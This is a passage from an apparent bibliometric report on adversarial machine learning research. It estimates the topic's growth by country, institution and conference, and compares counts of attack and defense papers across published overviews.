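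In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters of papers on making AI systems robust, understanding how they work and teaching them what people want. They started with 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They read titles from each cluster and kept 13, then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those and dropped every cluster in which less than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers, and three of the eight were about robustness.

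The largest cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all on creating adversarial examples or defending against them. Toner and Acharya estimated that 96 percent of its papers were relevant, plus or minus 10 points. The two smaller robustness clusters, with 967 and 781 papers, covered adversarial examples along with data poisoning, backdoors and software testing.

The three clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014. Output began to grow slowly in about 2015 and "really took off around 2017". This timing matches the arXiv series, and so does the size of the main cluster. Toner and Acharya used a version of the map from before August 2021, and 96 percent of 4,406 is about 4,200 papers. The total estimated from the arXiv figures for about that time is roughly 3,500. CSET's number should be somewhat higher because its literature also includes journal and conference papers.

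*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), a second CSET study, was done after an update had changed the clusters in the map. It examined 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used a word associated with trustworthy AI, such as "robustness", "security" or "privacy", in the title or abstract. The cluster on adversarial attacks, the closest match to Toner and Acharya's largest one, again grew rapidly from about 2017. The clusters on explainable AI and on federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data, also grew rapidly over the same period.

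As the cluster grew, the share of its papers that used one of the trust-related words rose from 25 to 57 percent. A researcher who counted only the papers with those words would therefore have overstated the cluster's growth by a factor of 2.3.

The two studies are not independent, since they use successive versions of the same map, and they are only partly independent of the arXiv series, because CSET's literature includes arXiv. The clusters also don't match the field exactly. The main one leaves out attacks on text classifiers, which have a separate cluster, and three of the six clusters that Toney and Probasco put under "adversarial attacks" are about people fooling face or iris scanners, for example with a blended photograph of two faces. Still, the growth begins at the same time, and the number of papers by 2021 is roughly the same, whether papers are counted by clustering, which doesn't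 use keywords, or from a list that one researcher maintained.

### Which countries the papers come from

The table gives ETO's counts of English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024, by the countries where the authors' organizations are based. Its last column is the percentage of each country's articles that also appear in ETO's second table. The second table seems to cover the most cited tenth of the literature, since its country shares imply a total of about 3,340 articles, out of an estimated 33,000.

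| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | In the most cited group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 11.7 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 35.0 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 39.8 | 20% |
| South Korea | 930 | 64% | 25.5 | 11% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 30.6 | 15% |
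| Canada | 867 | 42% | 26.7 | 13% |
| Japan | 710 | 12% | 20.7 | under 15% |
| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 44.9 | 22% |

An article with authors in China and in the United States counts once for each country, so the rows overlap. Articles without information about the authors' organizations are not counted for any country.

Toner and Acharya found clearly more American than Chinese papers in their robustness clusters, although both countries' output grew rapidly from 2018 to 2020. ETO's figures, which show China ahead, run four years later and cover a broader subject. Either difference could explain the change, and the growth rates in the table suggest that the later dates account for at least part of it.

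### What growth between two years hides

A percentage change says nothing about how many papers it represents. ETO gives totals for six years and a growth rate, but not the count for each year. If each country's output changed by a constant percentage every year, the total and the growth rate are enough to work out the first and last years. For a country with total S that grew by a factor g over five years, the yearly factor is r = g^(1/5) and the count for the first year is

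a = S × (r − 1) / (r⁶ − 1).

India's growth of 395 percent means that g = 4.95. This gives r = 1.377 and a = 249.

| Country | Estimated articles in 2019 | Estimated articles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,015 | 2,080 |
| United States | 1,060 | 965 |
| India | 250 | 1,235 |
| Germany | 160 | 140 |
| Singapore | 70 | 150 |

On these estimates, China and the United States published about the same number of articles in 2019, but by 2024 China published more than twice as many. India's annual output passed that of the United States during this period, although India published far fewer articles over the six years. India's growth rate was nearly four times China's, but annual output rose by about 1,000 articles in each country. Singapore's output grew by a larger percentage than China's, but by only about 80 articles a year. Germany's output fell by 13 percent, or about 20 articles a year,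 a decline that could result from a few research groups changing subject.

The estimates assume smooth change, but the real change may have been very uneven. Here are two invented histories for the United States, each with a total of 6,064 articles and 9 percent fewer articles in the last year than in the first.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 1,058 | 1,038 | 1,020 | 1,001 | 984 | 963 |
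| Boom and bust | 800 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,286 | 1,000 | 728 |

In the second history, output rises by 61 percent in three years and then drops by 43 percent in two. The "−9%" figure alone does not distinguish it from the first. The first history would suggest a gradual loss of interest, and the second a sudden move away from the topic after 2022, perhaps toward language models.

The 2024 count is probably incomplete, because ETO's sources can take two years or more to add recent publications. If a tenth of the American articles for 2024 were missing, the reported 9% decline would really be an increase of about 1% (0.91 / 0.9 = 1.01). The delay could explain at most a small part of the difference between the United States and India.

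The smooth estimates for all ten countries add up to about 3,200 articles in 2019 and 5,500 in 2024, an increase of roughly 70 percent. The number of papers on arXiv grew much faster, with the daily rate more than doubling between the two periods before September 2025. One reason may be that ETO uses a wider definition, and a broad subject with thousands of papers a year had less room to multiply than a new, narrow one. ETO's count for 2019 alone was about three times the length of Carlini's whole list, which had only recently passed 1,000 papers.

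### Citations per article

American articles averaged 43.3 citations and Chinese articles 25.9. American researchers published a third fewer articles but received more citations in total, about 263,000 compared with 233,000 (the average multiplied by the number of articles).

Part of the gap in average citations comes from age, because countries whose output grew quickly have newer articles, which have had less time to be cited. On the smooth estimates, 55 percent of India's articles date from 2023 or 2024, compared with 32 percent of those from the United States. India's average of 11.7 would therefore be low even if its articles were eventually cited as often as everyone else's.

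The age of the articles cannot fully explain the differences in citations. Singapore's output grew faster than China's, so its articles should be slightly newer on average, yet they average 44.9 citations each, the most of the ten countries. Australia's output grew nearly as fast as China's, and its articles average 39.8. Both countries also have a larger share of their articles in the most cited group than the United States does. International collaboration may contribute, since a small country gets full credit for every well-known article its researchers co-wrote.

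China still has more articles in the most cited group than any other country, with 1,084 to the United States' 854. American articles in that group average 226 citations and Chinese ones 129, so the United States has more of the articles with exceptionally many citations.

### Institutions and companies

Nine of the ten organizations with the most articles are Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences comes first with 545, followed by Tsinghua University with 384 and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences with 355. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences is part of the Academy, and researchers often name both as their employer, so the two counts probably share many articles. The exception is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, whose 282 articles are 44 percent of the country's total.

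The United States is second by country, but no American university is among the ten organizations with the most articles. Wuhan University was tenth with 204, so no American organization can have had more than 204 articles, about 3 percent of the US total. American research on the subject is spread over many institutions. By comparison, the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to 6 percent of China's articles.

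All nine Chinese organizations have more citations per article than China as a whole. Peking University and Tsinghua average about 57, well above the American average of 43.3. China's lower national average must therefore come from the many institutions outside the top ten.

Companies published a small share of the articles. Microsoft published 140, Tencent 128, Alibaba 125 and IBM 120. The ten most active companies together published at most 836, or 2.5 percent of the estimated world total. But their articles were often cited, with averages of 83.5 citations at Microsoft and 71.1 at Tencent.

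Nvidia's average of 238.9 citations per article is the highest of any company, but it is based on only 32 articles. A single article with 5,000 citations would contribute 156 to that average. State Grid, China's main electricity network operator, has the lowest average on the company list, with 19.1 citations per article across 36 articles.

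## What share of machine learning, vision and security conference papers the topic took

Almost anyone can post a paper on arXiv, but a conference selects its papers and publishes the full list, so the topic's share of that list shows how it fared against other research in the same community. Adversarial papers made up roughly 4 to 7 percent of submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2024, and the share seems to have fallen by the end of that period. There is less evidence for vision and security conferences. Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year share for the whole topic at any of the main conferences.

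### Why a share can fall while the count rises

A topic gains share only if it grows faster than the conference. If the number of papers on the topic grows by a fraction g and the conference grows by a fraction h, the share changes by

(1 + g) / (1 + h) − 1.

ICLR reviewed 18,791 papers in 2026 and 40,458 in 2027, an increase of 115 percent. Suppose 940 of the 2026 papers, or 5 percent, were about adversarial examples. If that number grew by half in 2027, to 1,410, the topic's share would drop to 3.5 percent. Keeping the share at 5 percent would require 2,023 papers.

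The table combines two sources. The ICLR totals come from *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), a study of how well reviewers' ratings tell papers apart. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts accepted papers in the main programs of five conferences from 2017 to 2025.

| Year | ICLR, reviewed | ICLR, accepted | ICML, accepted | NeurIPS, accepted | CVPR, accepted |
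|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 972 | 337 | 618 | 1,009 | 977 |
| 2019 | 1,565 | 502 | 767 | 1,428 | 1,293 |
| 2020 | 2,560 | 687 | 1,080 | 1,898 | 1,461 |
| 2021 | 2,978 | 859 | 1,178 | 2,334 | 1,655 |
| 2022 | 3,375 | 1,094 | 1,231 | 2,687 | 2,070 |
| 2023 | 4,833 | 1,573 | 1,865 | 3,218 | 2,352 |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 2,260 | 2,638 | 4,035 | 2,711 |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 3,703 | 3,402 | 5,286 | 2,862 |
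| 2026 | 18,791 | 5,355 | – | – | – |
| 2027 | 40,458 | – | – | – | – |

From 2018 to 2025, the number of accepted papers grew elevenfold at ICLR, a little over fivefold at ICML and NeurIPS, and threefold at CVPR. If a topic had five times as many papers in 2025 as in 2018 at each of these conferences, its share would fall by more than half at ICLR, fall slightly at ICML and NeurIPS, and rise by about 70 percent at CVPR. A topic's share at a single conference can therefore give a misleading picture of its growth.

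Growth was also uneven from year to year. The number of reviewed papers at ICLR rose by 13 percent in 2022 and by 115 percent in 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the 2027 total was about 14,000 papers above the trend of 2023 to 2025, when the conference grew by 54 percent a year. The review data cannot be used to test whether the jump came from AI tools that make papers easier to write, to which people often attribute it. A topic that had continued to grow at 54 percent a year would have lost a third of its share between 2025 and 2027, so a drop in a topic's share at ICLR 2027 would be weak evidence that researchers had lost interest in it.

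The ICLR series also has a small break in 2023. Up to 2022 it counts papers with final ratings, and from 2023 it includes papers that authors withdrew after reviewers had rated them. The 2027 figure is from early November 2026 and leaves out 492 papers already withdrawn by then and 1,682 that the organizers rejected without review. These differences are far too small to affect the overall pattern.

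### Submitted papers and accepted papers

A share of submissions shows what researchers chose to work on and send to a conference. A share of accepted papers also depends on what reviewers and organizers chose. The two are related as follows:

accepted share = submitted share × (topic's acceptance rate / overall acceptance rate).

A topic's share of accepted papers can rise while its share of submissions stays the same, if reviewers come to favor it. For example, if a topic makes up 5 percent of submissions, and a conference accepts 32 percent of papers on that topic but 26.5 percent of papers overall, the topic makes up 6 percent of accepted papers.

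Acceptance rates varied by topic at ICLR 2020. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) divided the conference's 2,560 submissions into eleven named topics and a remainder, and found "a wide range of acceptance rates" around the overall rate of 26.5 percent. Adversarial machine learning was one of the topics, but the paper shows topic sizes and acceptance rates only in a bar chart without printed values, so it gives no exact rate for adversarial papers.

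A paper belonged to a topic if it contained at least one of that topic's keywords, so it could belong to several topics. For adversarial machine learning, the keywords included "adversarial example", "adversarial attack", "adversarial training", "poison" and "backdoor", so the topic covered more than evasion. Of the 1,605 papers that matched at least one named topic, 772 matched several. A paper with a proof about the robustness of an image classifier, for example, could count as theory, computer vision and adversarial machine learning. The topics' shares therefore add up to more than 100 percent and cannot be compared directly with shares from a scheme that puts each paper in one class.

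Chance affects the accepted share too. In simulations by Tran and colleagues, a new set of reviewers would have accepted about 66 percent of the papers accepted in 2020. The figure ranged by topic from 59 percent for computer vision to 70 percent for generalization, which is how well a model performs on new data.

Luck in acceptance decisions can change a topic's share of a conference program. If 128 of the 2,560 submissions were on the topic and each had a 26.5 percent chance of acceptance, the expected number of accepted papers on the topic would be 34, with a standard deviation of 5. In about a third of cases, the topic's share of the program would be below 4.3 percent or above 5.7 percent, even though it made up exactly 5 percent of submissions. A change of half a percentage point between two years at a conference of that size would therefore be very weak evidence that the topic's share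 of submissions had changed.

### Submissions to ICLR, 2017 to 2024

ICLR is the best conference for measuring what researchers submit because, unlike most other leading machine learning conferences, it makes rejected papers public as well as accepted ones. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected the abstracts, author keywords and decisions for 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024.

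The topic classes came from the keywords that submitters gave their papers. Of the 200 most frequent keywords, very broad ones such as "deep learning" were dropped, and those with similar meanings were merged. Classes with fewer than 50 papers were also dropped, which left 45. Each paper could be in only one class, and papers were assigned to the rarer keywords first. In total, 53.4 percent of submissions were assigned to a class.

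The adversarial class is the second largest, with 870 papers. Only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has more.

| Class | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1,266 |
| Adversarial | 870 |
| Language models | 802 |
| Optimization | 790 |
| Graphs | 730 |
| Transformers | 557 |
| Large language models | 538 |

The ranking depends on how finely topics are divided into classes. "Language models" and "large language models" are separate classes, but combined they would rank first with 1,340 papers. The adversarial class combines nine keywords, none of which would rank near the top as a separate class. The most frequent are "adversarial robustness" (241 papers), "adversarial training" (217) and "adversarial examples" (196).

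The 870 papers are 3.6 percent of all submissions and 6.7 percent of the roughly 13,050 submissions that received a class. The lower figure would be right if no unclassified papers were about adversarial examples, and the higher one if the topic were as common among them as among the classified papers. The true share is probably closer to 3.6 percent, because an adversarial paper would usually have at least one of the nine keywords.

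However, the rule about rarer keywords moves some papers out of the class. A paper with the keywords "adversarial robustness" and "vision transformer" would presumably go to the class for vision transformers, a type of image model, because only 98 papers used the second keyword. The class also includes some papers that belong elsewhere, because "adversarial learning" and "adversarial training" can also describe GANs, which have their own class.

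González-Márquez and Kobak also conclude that adversarial examples "lost their popularity" over the period. To reach this conclusion, they used a language model to convert each abstract into a list of 768 numbers, then used a method called t-SNE to place the abstracts on a flat map with similar ones close together. They colored the points by year and by class and looked for regions where the years were unevenly mixed. GANs and recurrent neural networks (an older design for processing sequences) had also gone out of fashion, while diffusion models, which generate images, had become fashionable.

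The paper's claim that the topic lost popularity is a judgment by eye about its share of papers, and the paper does not give the number of adversarial submissions in each year. If adversarial papers had stayed at 3.6 percent of reviewed papers, there would have been about 35 in 2018 and about 250 in 2024, so the map would show far more recent points than old ones. If there were instead 150 in 2024, that would be more than four times as many as in 2018, but the share would have fallen to 2.2 percent and the region would look old on the map. The loss of popularity is therefore compatible with a growing number of papers.

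The dataset is open, so anyone could calculate the topic's share for each year by dividing the number of submissions in the adversarial class by that year's total. Authors may have changed their keywords over the years, for example from "adversarial examples" to "robustness" or "jailbreak", so a fall in the share could partly reflect a change in vocabulary.

The same maps suggest that counting submitted rather than accepted papers makes little difference at ICLR over the whole period. González-Márquez and Kobak found no systematic differences in scores or decisions between subfields, whereas Tran's group found that acceptance rates varied widely among topics. Both findings may be right, because Tran's group measured rates for a single year, when those of small topics would vary by chance. The maps cover eight years but would show only fairly large differences.

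Papers with "understanding", "rethinking" or a question mark in the title were concentrated in a few areas, including adversarial examples. The researchers take such titles as a sign that an area is controversial.

### Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

Khanbayov and Kurban looked for trends in accepted papers, using software that extracted keywords from titles and author keywords and merged variants of the same term. "Robustness" ranked seventh among the topics when they combined the average number of papers a year with recent growth. They describe its growth as "modest and variable", so its share of the total fell.

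Robustness scored 0.00 for growth on a scale from 0 to 1. The top of the scale is the growth of large language models, whose ratio of recent to early papers was about 300, so a topic that grew at an ordinary pace rounds to zero. Reinforcement learning also scored 0.00, although the number of papers on it rose every year.

"Robustness" is also a different topic from adversarial examples, since it includes work on images that are blurry, badly lit or otherwise unlike the training data, with no attacker involved. No label containing "adversarial" appears among the top 20 topics, perhaps because the merging step folded such labels into "robustness" or because the papers used many different terms.

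Some of the decline in the share of adversarial example papers may be a side effect of the growth of language model research. At the five conferences, which include the language-processing conference ACL, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, or less than 4 percent of the total. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19 percent. A topic that kept a constant share of all the other papers would have lost about 15 percent of its overall share in those three years. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 to 2,101 over the same period. If no paper belonged to both groups, a topic that kept a constant share of the remaining papers would have lost about 25 percent of its overall share, and any larger decline would need another explanation.

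A 2026 classification gives more detail on individual years, but only for a narrow part of the topic. It used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model labeled 2,328 papers (4.2 percent) as AI safety and sorted those into 17 areas. Adversarial robustness had 298 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately attack a model to find its failures, had 286 and probably includes much of the work on jailbreaks.

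| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The totals of accepted papers are reliable. They are within about 1 percent of Khanbayov and Kurban's totals in every year except 2021, when the gap is 7 percent.

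Adversarial robustness was the largest safety area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, overtook it in 2023. The number of robustness papers still rose. Only 114 safety papers of any kind appeared from 2019 to 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers must date from 2023 or later. That is an average of at least 46 a year, compared with at most 35 a year from 2020 to 2022. Robustness made up at most 13 percent of safety papers from 2023 on.

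This classification puts adversarial robustness at 0.5 percent of papers at the three conferences, or 1 percent together with red-teaming. These figures are far too low for the topic as a whole. The classifier labeled only nine papers from all three conferences as safety papers in 2019, when adversarial examples were already a major subject. The ICLR keyword data include 870 submissions in the adversarial class. At ICLR's average acceptance rate of 31 percent, about 270 of them would have been accepted, nearly as many as the classifier found at three conferences.

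The likely reason is the definition of safety, which centers on the most advanced AI systems and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. Research on fooling image models has little to do with either. The classifier used to sort the papers had a separate class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability, and another for general capabilities, and it probably put most work on image robustness in one of those. Its yearly figures help track robustness as a part of AI safety, but they are a poor measure of the topic's share of machine learning.

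The topic's share of machine learning conference papers therefore appears to have fallen, though the sources don't give a precise rate. The ICLR maps show its share of submissions declining by 2024, and robustness became less prominent among accepted papers up to 2025. This fits the arXiv counts, in which adversarial example research began to lag behind the rest of AI research sometime after 2021. Each source defines the topic differently, so their agreement is less likely to come from one faulty definition. But they do not agree on when the share peaked, because none gives a yearly series for the whole topic.

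### Vision conferences

The main source for computer vision is the 2021 survey by Akhtar and colleagues, which has a bar chart of the number of papers per year at leading vision and machine learning venues. The chart includes only papers that have "adversarial", "attack" or "defense" in the title and deal directly with attacks or defenses. The second condition excludes GAN papers, which often have "adversarial" in their titles.

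The title rule misses papers that describe the subject in other words, as many recent papers on the Waseda list do. It may miss a smaller share of papers from before 2021, if authors used "adversarial" more consistently then.

The chart shows the number of papers rising, but not their share of all conference papers. An average share can be estimated from the survey, which found more than 400 papers on the topic at the top six vision and machine learning venues in three years. If the six were ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, and the years were 2018 to 2020, the first four accepted 12,057 papers in total. Four hundred papers would be 3.3 percent of that total. Including all the papers at ICCV and ECCV would lower the share, probably to below 3 percent.

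That share is a little less than the 3.6 percent of ICLR submissions in the adversarial class. The comparison is rough because the ICLR figure covers a longer period and is based on keywords rather than titles. Still, the topic made up roughly one paper in 30 in both of these independent counts.

Akhtar and colleagues found that the machine learning venues published almost as many papers on the topic as the vision venues. If each group published about 200, the topic accounted for 2.4 percent of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The share at the vision conferences was probably similar or slightly higher, because they published somewhat fewer papers overall. The two groups differed more in the kind of work they published, with defenses more common at the machine learning venues.

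Most adversarial example papers at machine learning venues used image models for their experiments. A count of papers at CVPR, ICCV and ECCV therefore leaves out much of the research on fooling vision systems.

There seems to be no published figure for the topic's share of papers at the vision conferences after 2020. The topic would most easily have kept its share at CVPR, because that conference's program has grown the least. A topic with 45 papers at CVPR in 2020 would have needed 88 in 2025 to keep its share, compared with 243 at ICLR from the same starting number.

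### Security conferences

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best count for security. It found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defenses against them at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. That count includes papers on attacks other than adversarial examples, such as poisoning.

The 88 papers average about 29 a year, or about seven per conference per year. If IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS published about 1,500 papers in total over the same three years, the topic's share was just under 6 percent. This would be about twice the estimated share at vision and machine learning conferences, but part of the difference would come from the wider definition.

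About 55 of the 88 security papers (63 percent) focused on computer vision. Nearly nine in ten tested only neural networks, and four in five used standard benchmark datasets. In these respects many of the papers resembled those at machine learning conferences, and where they were published may have depended as much on the authors' research community as on the subject.

The count combines three years, so it cannot show whether the share was rising. Even a yearly share would not be very informative for a single security conference. With about seven papers a year, the number would normally vary by two or three, yet a rise from seven to ten would look like 43 percent growth. Combining the four conferences gives more stable figures, because the normal variation on about 29 papers a year is around five, or 18 percent.

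Security conferences have also grown abruptly. The NDSS Symposium reported that submissions nearly doubled in a year, from 694 to 1,311. Its organizers did not know why, but they noted that a Chinese ranking had just promoted NDSS to its top tier and that submissions from authors in China had then risen substantially. A ranking change has nothing to do with adversarial examples, but it can still affect the topic's share of submissions. If the new submissions covered the same mix of subjects as the rest, the topic's share would stay the same while its count nearly doubled. If few of them were about machine learning, the share could fall sharply even if the number of papers on the topic stayed the same.

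A newer conference, SaTML, deals entirely with secure and trustworthy machine learning, so the topic's share there is naturally high and is a poor measure of its standing in the wider field. Since it began in 2023, SaTML may have lowered the topic's share at older conferences such as IEEE S&P and ICLR by taking papers that would have gone to them, without reducing the amount of research. No yearly share of adversarial example papers appears to exist for SaTML or for the four older security conferences.

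### Papers outside the main programs

Conference shares count only the papers published at those conferences, which can be a small part of the research. For example, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviews 53 papers from 46 venues, counting arXiv as one, on attacks against spreadsheet-like data.

| Where the papers appeared | Share of the 53 papers |
|---|---|
| Conferences | 54.7% |
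| Journals | 26.4% |
| Workshops | 9.4% |
| Preprint only | 9.4% |

The review lists one paper each at IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS, and two or three at NeurIPS and ICML together. It lists none at ICLR, USENIX Security or the vision conferences. At most six of the 53 papers appeared at any of the ten main machine learning, vision and security conferences, so a count limited to those conferences would miss about nine papers in ten. No journal or conference published more than three of the 53.

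The rest appeared at venues in fields such as data mining, networking, software engineering and finance. Five papers exist only as preprints, including the one that the reviewers regard as the first general study of attacks on tabular data.

This scattering also makes the papers hard to find. A search of four databases returned 853 records, of which only 22 met the criteria. The other 31 papers came from following citations and searching Google Scholar, so the database search alone would have missed more than half of the included papers.

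Tabular data is probably an extreme case, since many industries use it and the subject has no conference of its own. Research on images is more concentrated, but most of it also appears outside the leading conferences. Akhtar and colleagues found just over 400 papers at six leading venues and more than 3,000 on arXiv over roughly the same period, so only about one in eight reached those venues.

Workshops account for some of the remainder. Many conferences host them alongside the main program, and researchers can present small new results there, but counts of main-program papers leave this work out. *Related Workshops*, a list on the website of the trustworthy machine learning workshop TSRML 2022, includes workshops on adversarial learning or machine learning security at ICML in 2019, at ICLR and CVPR in both 2020 and 2021, and at ICCV in 2021. The data-mining conference KDD held its fourth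 workshop on adversarial learning in 2022.

Conference shares would track the topic's place in the wider field if a constant fraction of its papers reached the main programs, but that fraction could easily change. Suppose researchers write 1,000 papers on the topic in one year and 1,200 in the next, while the fraction at the main conferences falls from 12 to 9 percent because more authors choose journals, workshops or SaTML. The number of papers at the main conferences then drops from 120 to 108. If the programs stay the same size, the topic's share falls by a tenth even though research on it grew by a fifth.

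## Whether attack papers outnumber defense papers

Attack papers outnumber defense papers by 1.24 to 1 in Zhang's May 2026 count of more than a thousand papers on AI security in general. The surplus of attack papers is smaller than the number of papers that came from a single overview of one kind of attack. For adversarial examples alone, counts from leading conferences suggest that defense papers were slightly more common than attack papers between about 2018 and 2021.

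### Zhang's 16 overviews

Zhang classified by hand the works cited in 16 systematization papers on AI security and privacy, most of them from IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and SaTML. Zhang labeled each work by its main contribution, counting evaluations of attack methods as attack research, and excluded surveys, datasets and works with no dominant contribution. Removing repeated titles left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, so attack papers made up 55 percent of the total.

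Zhang labeled each paper from its title and the overview's description of it, consulting the abstract only if the label was still unclear, and gives no figure for how often two readers would have agreed. Moving 63 papers, about 5 percent of the total, from attack to defense would make the two groups equal. Random mistakes would largely cancel out, but consistently labeling doubtful papers as attacks would inflate the attack count.

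Seven of the sixteen overviews in the collection are not about adversarial examples. Five are about privacy, including attacks that find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and two are about stealing models. Counting every citation in Zhang's appendix, these seven cite 278 attack papers and 129 defense papers, a ratio of 2.16. The other nine cite 509 and 434, a ratio of 1.17, but they include one overview about protecting chatbots from jailbreaks and others that deal partly with privacy or poisoning.

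Zhang also found a higher average ratio, 2.15, in the 15 other surveys for which the study gives a ratio. This figure is not comparable with 1.24, because it is an average of ratios. If one survey cites 30 attacks and 10 defenses, and another cites 10 and 30, their ratios are 3 and 0.33, which average 1.67, although together they cite equal numbers of each. The counts for the 15 surveys add up to 627 attacks and 374 defenses, a ratio of 1.68. The study gives no ratio for a survey of machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), which has 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Including it would lower the average ratio to 2.03 and the ratio of the totals to 1.45.

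### Leaving out one overview at a time

The gap between the numbers of attack and defense papers is by far the largest in two of the 16 overviews, both about adversarial examples. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) review attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. They searched the leading conferences for the words "transfer", "attack", "black-box" and "query", then followed citations in both directions. By Zhang's count, their overview cites 172 attack papers and only 5 defense papers.

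In *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) review methods for proving that no small change to an input can alter a network's prediction, and for training networks so that such proofs succeed. Their overview cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Both overviews are lopsided because of their subjects, so we can infer little from either about the balance of the whole field.

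The table shows how the ratio changes without them. The first three columns of figures add up the counts in Zhang's appendix, so a paper that three overviews cite counts three times. The last column counts each paper once.

| Overviews included | Attack citations | Defense citations | Ratio of citations | Ratio of unique papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 | 0.91 to 1.20 |
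| Without certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 | 1.56 to 1.81 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 | 1.14 to 1.70 |

The last column gives ranges because the appendix does not show which papers the overviews have in common. Suppose k of the 172 attack papers in the black-box overview also appear in another overview. Leaving out the black-box overview then removes 172 − k papers from the total, and the number of attack papers left is

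644 − (172 − k) = 472 + k.

Between 513 and 518 defense papers would remain. Attack papers would therefore still outnumber them only if k were at least 42 to 47, about a quarter of the black-box overview's attack papers. The overlap could easily be smaller, since the other overviews cover subjects such as speech recognition and federated learning. Zhang has published the data, so anyone could calculate k exactly.

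Several overviews cite some of the same papers, and removing these repeats also affected the ratio of attack papers to defense papers, which would otherwise have been 1.40. It lowered the count of attack papers by 143, or 18 percent, but the count of defense papers by only 45, or 8 percent. Different overviews evidently cite the same attack papers more often than the same defense papers.

If we leave out both of these overviews, attacks outnumber defenses whatever the overlap, and 11 of the remaining 14 overviews cite more attacks than defenses. Zhang's collection therefore supports an attack majority in AI security as a whole, but the size of that majority depends on which overviews existed. The seven on privacy and model theft account for nearly half of the remaining attack citations.

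### Differences between venues

Zhang's ratios vary much more between conferences than between most of the overviews' subjects.

| Venue | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| CCS | 1.95 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI (a general AI conference) | 0.71 |
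| CVPR | 4.64 |
| ICCV | 10.00 |
| ECCV | 17.00 |

Security venues published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defense papers, and AI venues published 332 attack papers and 297 defense papers. The other 123 attack papers and 131 defense papers, a ratio of 0.94, are preprints or come from other venues. The surplus of attack papers in Zhang's collection therefore comes entirely from the security and AI venues, and within AI it comes from the vision conferences.

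The three vision ratios are the most extreme but also the least reliable, because they rest on very few defense papers. The smallest counts that fit the ratios are 51 attacks and 11 defenses at CVPR, 10 and 1 at ICCV, and 17 and 1 at ECCV. The ICCV counts are probably at least 20 and 2, because the black-box overview alone cites about 15 attack papers from that conference. If the ECCV counts are 17 and 1, one more defense paper would cut the ratio from 17 to 8.5.

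Most of the attack papers counted at these conferences also seem to come from the black-box overview by Suya and colleagues, which cites roughly 27 from CVPR, 15 from ICCV and 14 from ECCV. Subtracting these from the counts above, and using 20 attacks and 2 defenses for ICCV, leaves 32 attacks and 14 defenses across the three conferences, or 2.3 to 1. The true ratio without this overview would be somewhat higher, because other overviews may cite some of the subtracted papers. Vision conferences probably do publish more attacks than defenses, but a ratio of 10 or 17 mostly reflects the search terms of one overview.

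### Changes over time

The gap between Zhang's attack and defense counts opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. The black-box overview again has a large influence, because it cites about 30 attack papers from 2021 alone and hardly any defenses from any year. Without it, the gap would have been smaller in the years when it seemed to be growing.

After 2022 both counts fall and the gap narrows, which Zhang attributes to citation lag. Overviews take time to write and publish, so recent papers have had little chance to appear in one. Of the 16 overviews, 11 came out in 2024 or earlier and could have cited few papers from 2024. The other five are from 2025 and cover membership inference, data leaks in federated learning (two overviews), quantum machine learning and jailbreak guardrails. The counts for the last years therefore reflect the balance in a few specialized subjects, and we can't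 use them to judge whether defense research has been catching up.

### Counts of whole conferences

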